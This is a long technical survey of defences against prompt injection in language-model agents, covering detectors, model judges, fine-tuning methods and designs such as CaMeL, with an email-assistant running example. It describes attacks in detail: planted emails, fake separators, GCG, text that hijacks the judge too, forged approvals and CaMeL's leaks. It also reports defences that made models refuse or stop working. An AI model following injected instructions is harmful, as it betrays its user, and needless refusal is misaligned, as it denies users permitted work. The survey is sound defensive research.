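One test for false alarms has 339 harmless texts containing words typical of attacks, and a detector should accept all of them. To find these trigger words, researchers ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of benign prompts, then compared the ranks. A word that ranked 50th in attacks and 2,000th in benign prompts would have a difference of 1,950, making it a likely trigger word. A language model and three human reviewers removed the irrelevant words, leaving 113. GPT-4o-mini then wrote sentences that each contained one, two or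 three trigger words, and people checked the results.

Li and Liu also built their own classifier, first called InjecGuard and now PIGuard. After ordinary training, they gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an injection, so any token it labelled an attack revealed a bias. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts containing the mislabelled tokens, added these texts to the training data and retrained the classifier from scratch. This method doesn't need NotInject, so the test remained separate from the training.

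Training a new classifier to rely less on single words raised accuracy on NotInject from 64.3% to 87.3% and the share of attacks caught from 76.0% to 77.4%. Continuing to train the biased classifier instead of starting again brought accuracy on NotInject to only 68.1%. Another method with the same aim did almost as well on NotInject but lowered the share of attacks caught to 65.5%.

| Detector | NotInject texts accepted | Other harmless texts accepted | Attacks caught |
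|---|---|---|---|
| First Prompt Guard | 0.9% | 26.8% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAI | 56.6% | 86.2% | 48.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.7% | 95.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 86.7% | 90.8% | 79.1% |
| PIGuard | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

Li and Liu compare the NotInject scores with the 50% that random guessing would achieve, which is a weak standard because a detector that accepted every text would score 100%. The table is useful because it includes all three measures. PIGuard comes close to GPT-4o on them and takes 15 milliseconds per text, while GPT-4o takes nearly eight seconds. The published version, *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reports a 30.4% improvement over the best existing model. The equivalent figure in the earlier version, 30.8%, was a relative improvement in average accuracy, from 63.8% to 83.5%.

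PIGuard still flagged 14.3% of the ordinary harmless texts. If Maria's emails were as hard to classify and one in 1,000 were an attack, PIGuard would raise more than 180 false alarms for each attack it caught. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms. *PIGuard onnx*, a version repackaged for other software, recommends 0.9 because the default of 0.5 blocks too much harmless text.

Trigger words are apparently less of a problem in newer classifiers. Mozilla.ai reports a false positive rate of about 3% for Prompt Guard 2 on NotInject, while the first version flagged almost every text.

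### Judges that find and remove injections

A model judge can use its general knowledge of language to detect a mismatch between an out-of-office request and a resignation letter. The simplest approach is to ask a general-purpose model whether the email contains an injection. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that this works well with a careful prompt and a recent model, although researchers had generally believed that it works badly.

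PromptArmor gives the judge each piece of outside text before the agent reads it. If the judge flags an injection, it must also copy out the injected words. Its copy may differ from the original in spacing or punctuation, so ordinary software searches for the same words in the same order, with any characters allowed between them. The software deletes the match and passes the rest to the agent. Maria's assistant would receive the planted email without the request for a resignation letter and could carry on with the out-of-office reply. However, if the judge leaves out some words in the middle, the software may delete legitimate text between the copied words.

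Shi and colleagues tested several models as judges on AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. They counted an attacker's goal as achieved if any of four fixed attack texts succeeded.

| Judge | False positive rate | Miss rate | Attack success rate | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.5% | 64.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.2% | 15.7% | 6.8% | 51.4% |
| GPT-4o | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 68.7% |
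| GPT-4.1 | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 72.0% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 76.4% |

The three better judges raised utility under attack because the agent could finish the user's task once the injection was gone. AgentDojo's tool filter, which withholds tools the task shouldn't need, also reduced attack success to 0.8% in this experiment, but utility under attack fell to 18.8%.

GPT-3.5, the oldest judge, couldn't interpret the term "prompt injection" without a definition. Adding one to its prompt cut the share of injections it missed from 60.2% to 15.7%, but raised its false positive rate from 0.1% to 11.2%.

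Model size also affected accuracy. Among Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the one with 0.6 billion parameters flagged 62.6% of clean texts. When it reasoned in writing before answering, it missed 75.7% of injections instead. Reasoning reduced the 8-billion-parameter model's miss rate from 26.6% to 15.8%, and the 32-billion-parameter model made almost no errors with or without reasoning. So a judge can be much smaller than the best available models, but the smallest models may be useless for this task.

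### Comparing intent with the task

Wang, Zhang and Gu (2025) argue that attackers can change their wording endlessly but always have to add a task that nobody authorised. Their system, *PromptSleuth*, therefore compares tasks rather than wording. A model summarises the authorised prompt and the untrusted prompt as tasks of two to five words each, then labels each untrusted task as related or unrelated to the authorised ones. If any task is unrelated, PromptSleuth flags the whole prompt.

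Suppose the authorised task is Maria's request, "draft out-of-office reply". The planted email's task, "send resignation letter", is unrelated, so PromptSleuth flags it. If the authorised task were instead the developer's general purpose, "manage email", the resignation letter could count as related because the assistant would send it by email. Wang and colleagues found errors of this kind, such as the model treating "write an email" and "send an email" as the same task. PromptSleuth can also wrongly flag legitimate mail, such as a colleague's request to approve an invoice, because it too is unrelated to an out-of-office reply.

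The team built a new test with three levels. The easy level uses established attack techniques. The medium level adds new ones, such as emotional appeals and fictional settings. The hard level mixes several tasks in a single prompt, some legitimate and some not. PromptArmor missed 3.7% of attacks at the easy level, 12% at the medium level and 35% at the hard level, where it also flagged 12% of benign prompts. DataSentinel, another team's detector trained to spot injections, made no errors at the easy level. At the hard level, it flagged every benign prompt and still missed 28% of the attacks.

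The decline is a strong reason to be cautious about results on familiar attacks, but some of the figures are odd. At the medium level, four defences that only reword or rearrange the prompt had a false positive rate of 100% and miss rates of 88% to 99%, so reversing their verdicts would make most of them correct. These defences don't label texts, so their error rates depend on how the researchers turned a model's answers into verdicts. The PromptArmor and DataSentinel results are easier to interpret because both are detectors.

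PromptSleuth made almost no errors on the full test with GPT-5-mini as its model. With GPT-4.1-mini it missed 0.1% of attacks but flagged 14.5% of benign prompts, mostly because it misclassified task-like sentences in a document as injected tasks. Its good results are unsurprising, since its developers designed the test around the same idea as the defence. On AgentDojo, which they did not design, PromptSleuth with GPT-5-mini missed 3.4% of attacks and flagged 2.4% of benign prompts.

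### A debate among models

A single judge may decide too early. *CourtGuard* (Wu and Maslowski, 2025) has a prosecution model argue that the email is an injection, a defence model argue that it's harmless, and a judge model read both arguments and decide. For the planted email, the prosecution might point out that it gives orders to the assistant, while the defence might argue that it is an ordinary message about someone leaving a job. The prosecution and defence can run at the same time, but the system still needs three model calls where a single judge needs one.

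Wu and Maslowski compared the debate with a single judge, using three small models that can run on a local computer.

| Model | System | *LLMail-Inject* attacks caught | NotInject texts accepted | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Single judge | 95.7% | 58.5% | 77.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Debate | 73.8% | 73.6% | 73.7% |
| Llama 3.3 8B | Single judge | 59.8% | 90.6% | 75.2% |
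| Llama 3.3 8B | Debate | 14.9% | 94.6% | 54.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | Single judge | 17.4% | 99.1% | 58.3% |
| Phi-4-mini | Debate | 25.6% | 99.1% | 62.4% |

With Gemma and Llama, the debate produced fewer false alarms but also caught fewer attacks. With Phi, it caught more contest attacks and made no difference on NotInject. On a separate set of jailbreaks, it caught fewer attacks with all three models. The debate seems to have mostly made the verdicts more lenient, much as raising a threshold would. The average fell for two of the three models, which suggests that the verdicts also became less accurate.

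Wu and Maslowski suggest, speculatively, that a single judge can act on cues that it doesn't state, whereas a judge in a debate has to rely on explicit arguments. They tuned the prompts on Gemma with only 19 examples and used the same prompts for every model, so better prompts might change the comparison.

### Judges that apply a written policy

PromptArmor always checks for injections. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead applies whatever written policy its operator supplies. For Maria's assistant, the policy might allow an email to contain requests to Maria but not instructions to the assistant. Given a different policy, the same model could check the homework assistant.

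The policy has to cover difficult cases. An attacker could address the request for a resignation letter to Maria herself, which this policy would permit, and hope that the assistant acts on it. Each sentence added to close a gap adds tokens to every later check.

There is less evidence about how well such judges detect injections than for PromptArmor. Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* notes that developers train most guardrail models on an agent's inputs and outputs, not on its inner workings. WashU Engineering's *Model developed in Ning Zhang lab recognized by Mozilla* quotes the finding that customisable judges still struggle to detect malfunctions in function calls, the structured commands an agent uses to operate its tools. A judge that can apply a policy to an email may therefore be much less reliable at checking what the agent is about to do.

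### How an email can deceive its judge

A small classifier only produces a score, so it can misclassify an email but can't follow instructions in it. A model judge does follow instructions, and it receives them in the same sequence of tokens as the email. An attacker can therefore write one passage in the email for Maria's assistant and another for the judge.

PromptSleuth puts its own instructions in the system prompt and the material to be checked in the user's message, and tells the model to treat that material as data. This probably helps, but Ye and colleagues' experiments with role tags suggest it isn't reliable protection.

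*PromptArmor* shows that a model that is vulnerable as an agent can still be a good judge. The fixed attacks succeeded 55% of the time against GPT-4.1 as an undefended agent, but GPT-4.1 missed only 0.1% of them as a judge. One likely reason is that the attacks were written to hijack an agent, so they use openly commanding language, which the judge looks for. An attacker who knows about the judge has to write text that hijacks the agent and also gets past the judge, either by not looking like an instruction or by hijacking the judge too.

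Shi and colleagues tested this with AgentVigil, a program that repeatedly changes attack texts and keeps those that succeed. When it searched against agents protected by PromptArmor, its best texts succeeded 0.3% of the time. On undefended agents, the same texts succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 70% for texts found by searching without the defence, so adapting to the judge seems to have weakened the attacks. But this was one automated search, and the stronger attacks by Nasr and colleagues defeated most of the detectors they tried.

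A judge can also misclassify an email without following any instructions in it. If Maria had asked a colleague to email her a draft resignation letter, nothing in the email would prove that she had. The judge would need the earlier conversation as context, but giving it access to more of Maria's mail would add cost and give attackers more places to put text.

Restricting the judge's output limits what an attacker can achieve by deceiving it. If the judge has no tools and the surrounding software accepts only "yes" or "no", the worst result is a wrong verdict. PromptArmor's judge can do slightly more because it chooses text to delete. If one search result contained several emails, an attacker who deceived the judge might be able to make it delete part of someone else's message.

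### Which figures are comparable

The safest comparisons are between methods tested in the same experiment. For example, Li and Liu ran PIGuard and GPT-4o on the same texts, and Wu and Maslowski tested the single judge and the debate on the same prompts.

Results can differ between papers even when the benchmark has the same name. Shi and colleagues reported that PromptArmor missed 0.1% of AgentDojo injections with GPT-4.1, while Wang and colleagues measured 11.7%, apparently with the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. The *LLMail-Inject* results also come from different samples: Prompt-shield's rules were tested on 1,000 attacks from the contest's first phase, while Wu and Maslowski used 5,000 from both phases. The difference between 97.8% and 95.7% therefore doesn't show that rules are better than a judge.

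NotInject is the closest thing to a common standard, since most teams used all or nearly all of its 339 texts, but it measures only false alarms. Prompt-shield's rules and the Phi judge each flagged about 0.9% of those texts but missed most of the attacks in at least one other test.

Delays are not comparable between papers either. Meta measured 92 milliseconds for the larger Prompt Guard 2, while Datta and Rajasekar measured 16 to 26 milliseconds. Wang and colleagues' times for judges include network delay, and even a trivial question took GPT-4.1-mini 1.5 seconds.

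Suppose a model judge reads 300 tokens of instructions and a 500-token email, then writes 300 tokens. At the prices Wang and colleagues list for GPT-5-mini, checking 100,000 such emails would cost roughly $80, compared with about $2 for the larger Prompt Guard 2.

| Type | Evidence on accuracy | Cost | How to update it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | Caught 978 of 1,000 contest attacks but 1 of 60 deepset attacks; flagged 0.9% of NotInject | Almost no computation | Add or edit a rule |
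| Tests for improbable text or changes of style | Style test caught none of 30 injections in new documents | Very little for style; perplexity needs a small language model | Change the features or threshold |
| Similarity to stored attacks | With rules, caught 14 of 60 deepset attacks and flagged 3.8% of NotInject; alone, caught none of 20 reworded attacks | Little computation, rising with the number of stored attacks | Store the new attack or add synonyms |
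| Small classifiers | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) caught 97.5% of attacks in Meta's private test but 1.5% in BIPIA; PIGuard caught 77.4% in its own test and flagged 12.7% of NotInject | Roughly 15 to 100 milliseconds; Groq charges $0.04 per million tokens for Prompt Guard 2 | Retrain; the JavelinGuard models took one to four hours on one processor |
| Single judge that removes injections | PromptArmor missed 0.1% on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1; in another team's hard test it missed 35% | One call to a large model; 1.6 seconds with GPT-4.1-mini and 13 with GPT-5-mini | Edit the prompt or replace the model |
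| Comparison of intent and task | PromptSleuth with GPT-5-mini missed 3.4% and flagged 2.4% on AgentDojo | Slightly slower than PromptArmor on the same models | Redefine which tasks count as related, or replace the model |
| Debate | Fewer false alarms than a single judge with two of three models on NotInject, but usually more missed attacks | Three model calls, two of them in parallel | Edit the prompts or replace the models |
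| Judge with a written policy | Little direct evidence on injections; customisable judges struggle with faulty function calls | One model call that also processes the policy | Edit the policy |

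## Training the protected model to ignore injected instructions

Maria's assistant already has to process the planted email. If its developer can train it to treat emails only as material to work on, the developer doesn't need to run a separate detector, and no legitimate email gets blocked. The usual method is fine-tuning, which continues a finished model's training on a smaller set of examples chosen for one purpose. Researchers have also tried changing how the model represents the email and adding a few learned tokens to its input.

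### Separate channels for instructions and data

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) proposed that applications send the instruction and the data as two separate inputs. The software still joins them before the model processes them, but with reserved tokens between them that nobody can type. It deletes any text in the data that imitates these tokens, and repeats the search until nothing changes because deleting one imitation can join the text around it into another. This filtering stops attackers from using exact copies of the separators to add a fake answer to the user's task, followed by a fake new instruction. Such attacks had succeeded 96% of the time on an undefended Llama model.

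The team then trained the model on ordinary examples of instructions, data and answers. They left half of the examples unchanged. In the other half, wherever there was data, they added a second instruction to it, sometimes after a fake answer. The correct response was always the answer to the original instruction. For example, if the instruction asks whether an email is trying to sell something and the email ends with an order to print a word, the model should still answer yes or no.

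After training, attacks written by hand succeeded at most 2% of the time, and the quality of ordinary answers hardly fell. However, GCG, an automated attack that uses the model's parameters to search for effective strings of characters, still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama and 56% on Mistral.

### Preferred and rejected answers

StruQ's training makes the right answer more likely without directly making the attacker's answer less likely. A model can produce so many different answers that the first change may have little effect on the second. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, therefore trained models on pairs of answers. One of their examples has these parts:

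- **Instruction:** write a Python function for the task in the data.
- **Data:** a request to determine whether a number is prime, followed by the injected question "Do dinosaurs exist?"
- **Preferred answer:** a function that tests for prime numbers.
- **Rejected answer:** a sentence saying that dinosaurs are extinct.

The dinosaur question and its answer come from another example in the same public dataset. Software can therefore build thousands of pairs without anyone writing attacks or rating answers.

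SecAlign uses a standard method called direct preference optimisation. Let *P* be the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and *P*<sub>0</sub> the probability that the original model gives to it. For each pair, training reduces this loss:

loss = −ln *σ*(*β* × [ln(*P*(preferred) ÷ *P*<sub>0</sub>(preferred)) − ln(*P*(rejected) ÷ *P*<sub>0</sub>(rejected))])

Here *σ*(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>), which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *β* is a constant the team set to 0.1. When training starts, *P* equals *P*<sub>0</sub>, so both logarithms are 0, *σ*(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training leaves the prime-number function as likely as before but lowers the logarithm of the dinosaur answer's probability by 20. The term in square brackets is then 20, *σ*(2) is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13.

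In the original tests on Llama 3 8B, the strongest automated attack succeeded 97% of the time without a defence, 45% with StruQ and 8% with SecAlign. That was a large improvement for 2024, but later work found serious problems.

### An agent that stopped working

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied SecAlign to the larger Llama 3.3 70B and tested it on AgentDojo's user tasks. The share of tasks the model completed when there was no attack fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. SecAlign's training examples had always put the injected instruction at the end of the data, so the model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, the user's request comes after the system prompt's instructions, so the model ignored the request and often returned nothing.

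The team changed SecAlign by putting about half of the injections at the beginning of the data and having the undefended model write both answers in each pair. The original answers came from an older model, so SecAlign had also been training Llama to imitate that model's style.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | User tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 14.7% |
| SecAlign | 6.2% | 0% |
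| Model's own answers only | 15.5% | 0% |
| Varied positions only | 15.5% | 0% |
| Both changes (Meta SecAlign) | 84.5% | 1.9% |

The zeros in the last column are weak evidence of security, since an agent that does nothing can't be hijacked. The rise in completed tasks to 84.5% is also a misleading measure of the defence, because the undefended Llama often failed to call a tool or repeated the same calls, and retraining reduced both faults for reasons the team couldn't determine. On three other models, Meta SecAlign lowered the share of completed tasks by 1 to 2 percentage points, which is probably a better estimate of its effect on task completion. All these AgentDojo runs also repeated the user's request after the untrusted text, so the low attack rates aren't due to training alone.

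Meta SecAlign is still vulnerable to a determined attacker. The GCG attack succeeded against the 70B model in 47.1% of cases, down from 98.1% without the defence, and Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences, including StruQ and Meta SecAlign. Hermon and colleagues found that SecAlign models often drop text that looks like an instruction, but when asked to paraphrase commands, Meta SecAlign got 78.9% right, compared with 19.8% for the undefended model.

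### The instruction hierarchy

StruQ and SecAlign assume the user is honest, so they can't stop a pupil who wants a finished essay. The instruction hierarchy, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2024, also covers dishonest users. It ranks sources of text from most to least trusted: system, developer, user and tool output.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the hierarchy using sets of responses. Let *B*<sub>0</sub> contain every possible response, and let *C*<sub>i</sub> contain the responses that satisfy the instructions from source *i*. Starting with the most trusted source:

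*B*<sub>i</sub> = *B*<sub>i−1</sub> ∩ *C*<sub>i</sub> if the two sets overlap, and otherwise *B*<sub>i</sub> = *B*<sub>i−1</sub>

If the developer forbids finished essays and a pupil asks for one, no response can satisfy both, so the model ignores the pupil's request. The model should write comments in French if the pupil asks for them, because it can do so while still following the developer's instruction.

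The rule works less well for Maria. Her assistant could both draft the out-of-office reply and send the resignation letter, so the two instructions don't strictly conflict. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) notes that the original training also taught models to ignore lower-priority requests for unrelated tasks. That covers the resignation letter, but the model then has to judge which tasks are unrelated, as PromptSleuth does. SecAlign avoids this judgement by training the model to ignore every instruction in the data. But a user may want an agent to follow instructions in a document, such as the steps in a manual.

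Training a model on the hierarchy can also teach it to refuse too much. If every example with a password calls for a refusal, the model may refuse whenever it encounters a password. Guo and colleagues therefore included requests that only look forbidden, such as one for a password that the developer has said is not confidential, and counted refusing them as a failure. They kept the tasks simple enough for a short program to check the answers. Another model wrote the conflicting messages, tested them on the model being trained and revised them.

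After this training, GPT-5-Mini's average resistance across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its resistance to people who adapted their attacks rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. In a test similar to the homework assistant, where users try to get a tutor to reveal the answer to a maths problem, resistance rose from 96% to 99%. Scores in science and mathematics barely changed, but the share of chat answers that beat those of o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%. A measure of how much users would like the answers also fell, from 0.46 to 0.40. These small losses affect every user, including those who never encounter an attack.

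### Marking each token as data

A model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. Normally, the word "send" has the same embedding in Maria's request as in the planted email, and the model has to infer from context which one is a command. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) gave every data token a different embedding by rotating the usual one. They divided the numbers into pairs and rotated each pair by 90 degrees, so that (*a*, *b*) becomes (−*b*, *a*).

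This method adds no parameters and preserves the distances between embeddings, so the model can reuse much of what it has learned. The application marks which tokens are data, so an attacker can't change the marking by typing a fake separator.

The model still needs training to use the difference. Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six models on ordinary instructions, without any attacks. They measured how well each model followed a stray instruction when it appeared in the instruction part and ignored it when it appeared in the data. ASIDE improved this score by 12 to 44 points over the same models with ordinary embeddings and separators. Average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of injections, but only from 45% to 36% on another. So a clear marker helps, but it doesn't ensure that the model will ignore marked instructions. A developer could presumably get more protection by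 combining the marker with training on attacks.

### Five tokens that an application can switch off

Retraining a model changes it for every user. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead left the model's parameters unchanged and trained only five new embeddings, which the application puts before the input. On Llama 3.1 8B, each embedding has 4,096 numbers, so training adjusts only 20,480. The training uses the same kind of examples as StruQ.

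Maria's assistant could use the tokens when it reads her mail and leave them out when it edits a speech she wrote herself. Without them, the model behaves exactly as it did before. The provider can also process requests with and without the tokens in the same batch.

The numbers in the new embeddings are, on average, more than 100 times larger than those in the embeddings of ordinary words, which may be why a written warning doesn't work as well. On one test with Llama 3.1 8B, injections succeeded 71.4% of the time without a defence, 50.6% with a written reminder to ignore instructions in the data, and 2.8% with the five tokens.

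The tokens were generally less effective than retraining against GCG. The table shows how often it succeeded on four small models.

| Model | No defence | DefensiveTokens | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 94.7% | 37.5% | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.2% | 24.6% | 17.3% | 1.0% |
| Falcon3 7B | 94.2% | 59.4% | 48.8% | 81.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.7% | 73.6% | 46.2% | 64.9% |

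SecAlign was the best defence on both Llama models and the worst on Falcon, so a result on one model does not reliably predict the result on another. Results on the same model also vary with the details of training and testing. In the *Meta-SecAlign* experiments, which used a different input format and different training answers, GCG succeeded 28.8% of the time against SecAlign on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 1.0% here.

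### What developers report about their models

AI companies publish system cards, which describe their tests of a new model. The table combines figures from these cards with OpenAI's research on GPT-5.6. VentureBeat reported the results for Claude Opus 4.6, Digital Applied (2026) reported the coding result for Claude Fable 5, and The Decoder reported the other Claude results. All the figures date from February to July 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

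| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, extended reasoning | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, extended reasoning | 200 | 78.6%, or 57.1% with added safeguards |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | General test by Gray Swan, a security company | 15 | 2.8% |
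| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | – | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI's copy of a public contest in indirect injection | Average over attempts | Below 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct injections by OpenAI's attack model | Average over attempts | 0.05% |

Resistance seems to be improving. On Gray Swan's test, the rate of successful attacks within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. But most rows of the table are not comparable.

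One reason is the number of attempts. If each attempt on the graphical interface had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts would be 79%. Attacks on Opus 4.6 took 200 attempts to reach about the same rate, which suggests that some scenarios were easy to attack and others very hard. An average success rate per attempt is also much lower than a rate within 15 attempts. If attempts were independent, a 2.0% success rate within 15 attempts would mean about 0.13% per attempt.

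The tests also differ in which safeguards they include. The Opus 5 browser result is for Anthropic's own software, while OpenAI's copy of the contest left out safeguards outside the model. Companies also change their tests. A new benchmark was part of Anthropic's basis for claiming that Claude Sonnet 5 resists injection better than its predecessor.

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), measured the 0.05% with injections from the same attack model whose injections OpenAI had used to train GPT-5.6. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained this attacker alongside several defending models. The defenders were rewarded for resisting its injections and finishing their tasks, so training pushed the attacker to produce stronger ones. On especially strong attacks and unfamiliar kinds of task that Wallace and colleagues had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between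 just over 50% and 89% of injections. Some of the failures may be scoring errors, but these figures are probably a better guide than the 0.05% to how the model would handle new attacks.

*Meta-SecAlign* compares its model with commercial ones on identical attacks, though the commercial models are older. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time against GPT-5 and 2.3% against Google's Gemini 3 Pro. On SEP, a test whose injections ask for harmless things such as the main use of a bed, at least one of six versions of the injection succeeded in 52.6% of cases for GPT-5 and 74.6% for Gemini, compared with 4.0% for Meta SecAlign. The commercial developers may have concentrated on preventing harmful actions, which would be reasonable for an email agent but less so for a system that screens CVs.

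### Cheap to run, but hard for customers to change

A retrained model needs no extra computation per request. Five DefensiveTokens add only 1% to the length of a 500-token email.

The computation needed for training varies enormously. Meta SecAlign took seven hours on eight H200 processors for the 70B model, which would cost $224 at a rental price of $4 per processor-hour. The 8B version took less than half an hour on eight H100s, and DefensiveTokens took an hour on four older A100s. OpenAI's attack model, by contrast, used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. A developer also has to test each new version on the work its customers do. SecAlign's original evaluation measured the quality of general answers and did not detect the damage to agents.

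An operator who has the model's parameters can adjust the strength of Meta SecAlign without retraining. The method stores its changes as an add-on to the original parameters:

*W*<sub>new</sub> = *W* + (*α* ÷ *r*) × *BA*

*W* is one of the model's original tables of numbers, *B* and *A* are two much smaller tables that training produces, and *r* is a fixed size. Setting *α* to 0 restores the original model, and raising it towards the value used in training gradually strengthens the defence. In tests on the 70B model, raising *α* lowered attack success considerably and average ability only slightly.

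Companies that rent a closed model have none of these options and depend on its owner to retrain it. Until the owner acts, an injection that works against Maria's assistant may also work against many other applications built on the same model.

DefensiveTokens would give those customers some control, because the model's owner could release the tokens and let customers decide when each application uses them. Replacing five embeddings is also much safer than replacing a model, since customers can remove the embeddings if they cause problems. But only the owner of a closed model could train new tokens, because training them requires access to the model's parameters.

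## Limiting what an injected instruction can do

Training makes Maria's assistant less likely to follow the instructions in the planted email, but it still might. Architectural defences assume that some injections will deceive the model, and limit what it can do once deceived. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states the principle behind most of them: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

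The fixed plan, a simple design, restricts the model more than AgentDojo's tool filter does. Before reading any mail, the model chooses its exact tool calls, here one to read Maria's messages and one to save a draft, so the planted email can't add a third. However, the model still reads the email before it writes the draft, so the attacker can change what the draft says.

### The two-model pattern

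Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but it never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary program called the controller runs the tool calls and stores the results under names such as VAR1. Maria's request would go through these steps:

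1. The privileged model reads her request and writes a call that fetches her recent messages.
2. The controller runs the call, stores the messages as VAR1, and gives the privileged model only that name.
3. The privileged model writes an instruction to find the dates of Maria's leave in VAR1. The controller sends this to the quarantined model with the real messages filled in, and stores the answer as VAR2.
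4. The privileged model writes a call that saves a draft containing VAR2, and the controller inserts the text.

The quarantined model may well follow the instructions in the planted email and write a resignation letter instead of finding the dates. The letter would appear in a draft, where Maria could notice it. The quarantined model cannot send the letter, and the instruction to send it never reaches the privileged model.

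Willison's one exception lets the quarantined model pass the privileged model an answer from a fixed set of categories, because ordinary software can check that the answer belongs to the set. Willison called the whole solution "pretty bad", since it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake could let untrusted text reach the privileged model.

The pattern also has a flaw that researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out. Suppose Maria asks the assistant to email her leave dates to her deputy, whose address is in a recent message. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the address must come from the quarantined model. A planted email can make that model return the attacker's address. The assistant then follows its plan and sends Maria's dates to the attacker.

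### How CaMeL tracks where values come from

Google DeepMind's answer to this flaw is a system called CaMeL, which Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains in detail. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted version of the programming language Python. For Maria's request, the program might look like this:

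```
messages = read_inbox(last=20)
deputy = ask_quarantined("Find the deputy's address", messages, EmailAddress)
dates = ask_quarantined("Find the dates of leave", messages, DateRange)
send_email(to=deputy, body="Maria is away: " + dates)
```

The model writes this program before any tool runs, using only Maria's request and the tool descriptions. An interpreter then runs the program line by line. The second and third lines call the quarantined model, whose answers must have the stated types, so it can't return a resignation letter where a date is required. The planted email also can't add a second `send_email` call addressed to the chief executive.

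The interpreter attaches labels to every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of label, one recording a value's sources and the other who may read it. Values computed from other values keep a record of that origin. `deputy` comes from `messages`, which strangers can write to, so the interpreter treats `deputy` as untrusted.

Before every tool call, the interpreter runs a security policy, a short function that examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, and then allows or denies the call. A policy for `send_email` might require that Maria has already marked the recipient as trusted. If the planted email has replaced the deputy's address with the attacker's, the call fails this check and the application can ask Maria about it. Another policy could stop the assistant from sending private data to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

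The design can also improve privacy. Extracting a date is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on Maria's own computer. The company that supplies the privileged model would then never receive her mail.

### What the guarantee covers

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call the central property control-flow integrity. An agent has it if its tool calls always follow a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data may determine which of the plan's branches the agent takes, but it can't add a new one. Security policies also limit the arguments of each call.

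This means no email can make Maria's assistant use a tool in a way her request didn't provide for. If the policies are right, no email can redirect a message or payment to the attacker either. These protections don't depend on how well any model resists injected instructions, so an attacker gains nothing by searching for better wording.

Several harms remain possible:

- The planted email can make the quarantined model return wrong dates, leave out a message or write a false summary. It can also change the body of an email that Maria did ask the assistant to send, if that body contains free text from the quarantined model.
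- If Maria asks the assistant to pay an invoice once a colleague has approved it, a forged approval can trigger the payment, because the payment was already one branch of the plan.
- The assistant's answer can deceive Maria herself. Willison gives the example of an answer that contains private data in scrambled form and tells the user to paste it into an attacker's website.
- Like StruQ and SecAlign, these designs trust the user, so they don't stop jailbreaks. They also don't protect Maria if she pastes an attacker's text into her own request.

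The guarantee also depends on software that tracks every value correctly. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes two ways CaMeL can leak a secret. The first arises when a secret determines whether a line of the program runs. If the line runs, CaMeL marks as secret any variable that the line changes. If it doesn't run, the variable keeps its public label, although its unchanged value also reveals something about the secret. The second leak comes from the software that retries failed programs. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest.

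It is unclear how easily an outsider who plants an email could exploit either leak, because the outsider doesn't write the program. Garby and colleagues designed a programming language for agents, with a computer-checked proof that it tracks information correctly. An agent they built in it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

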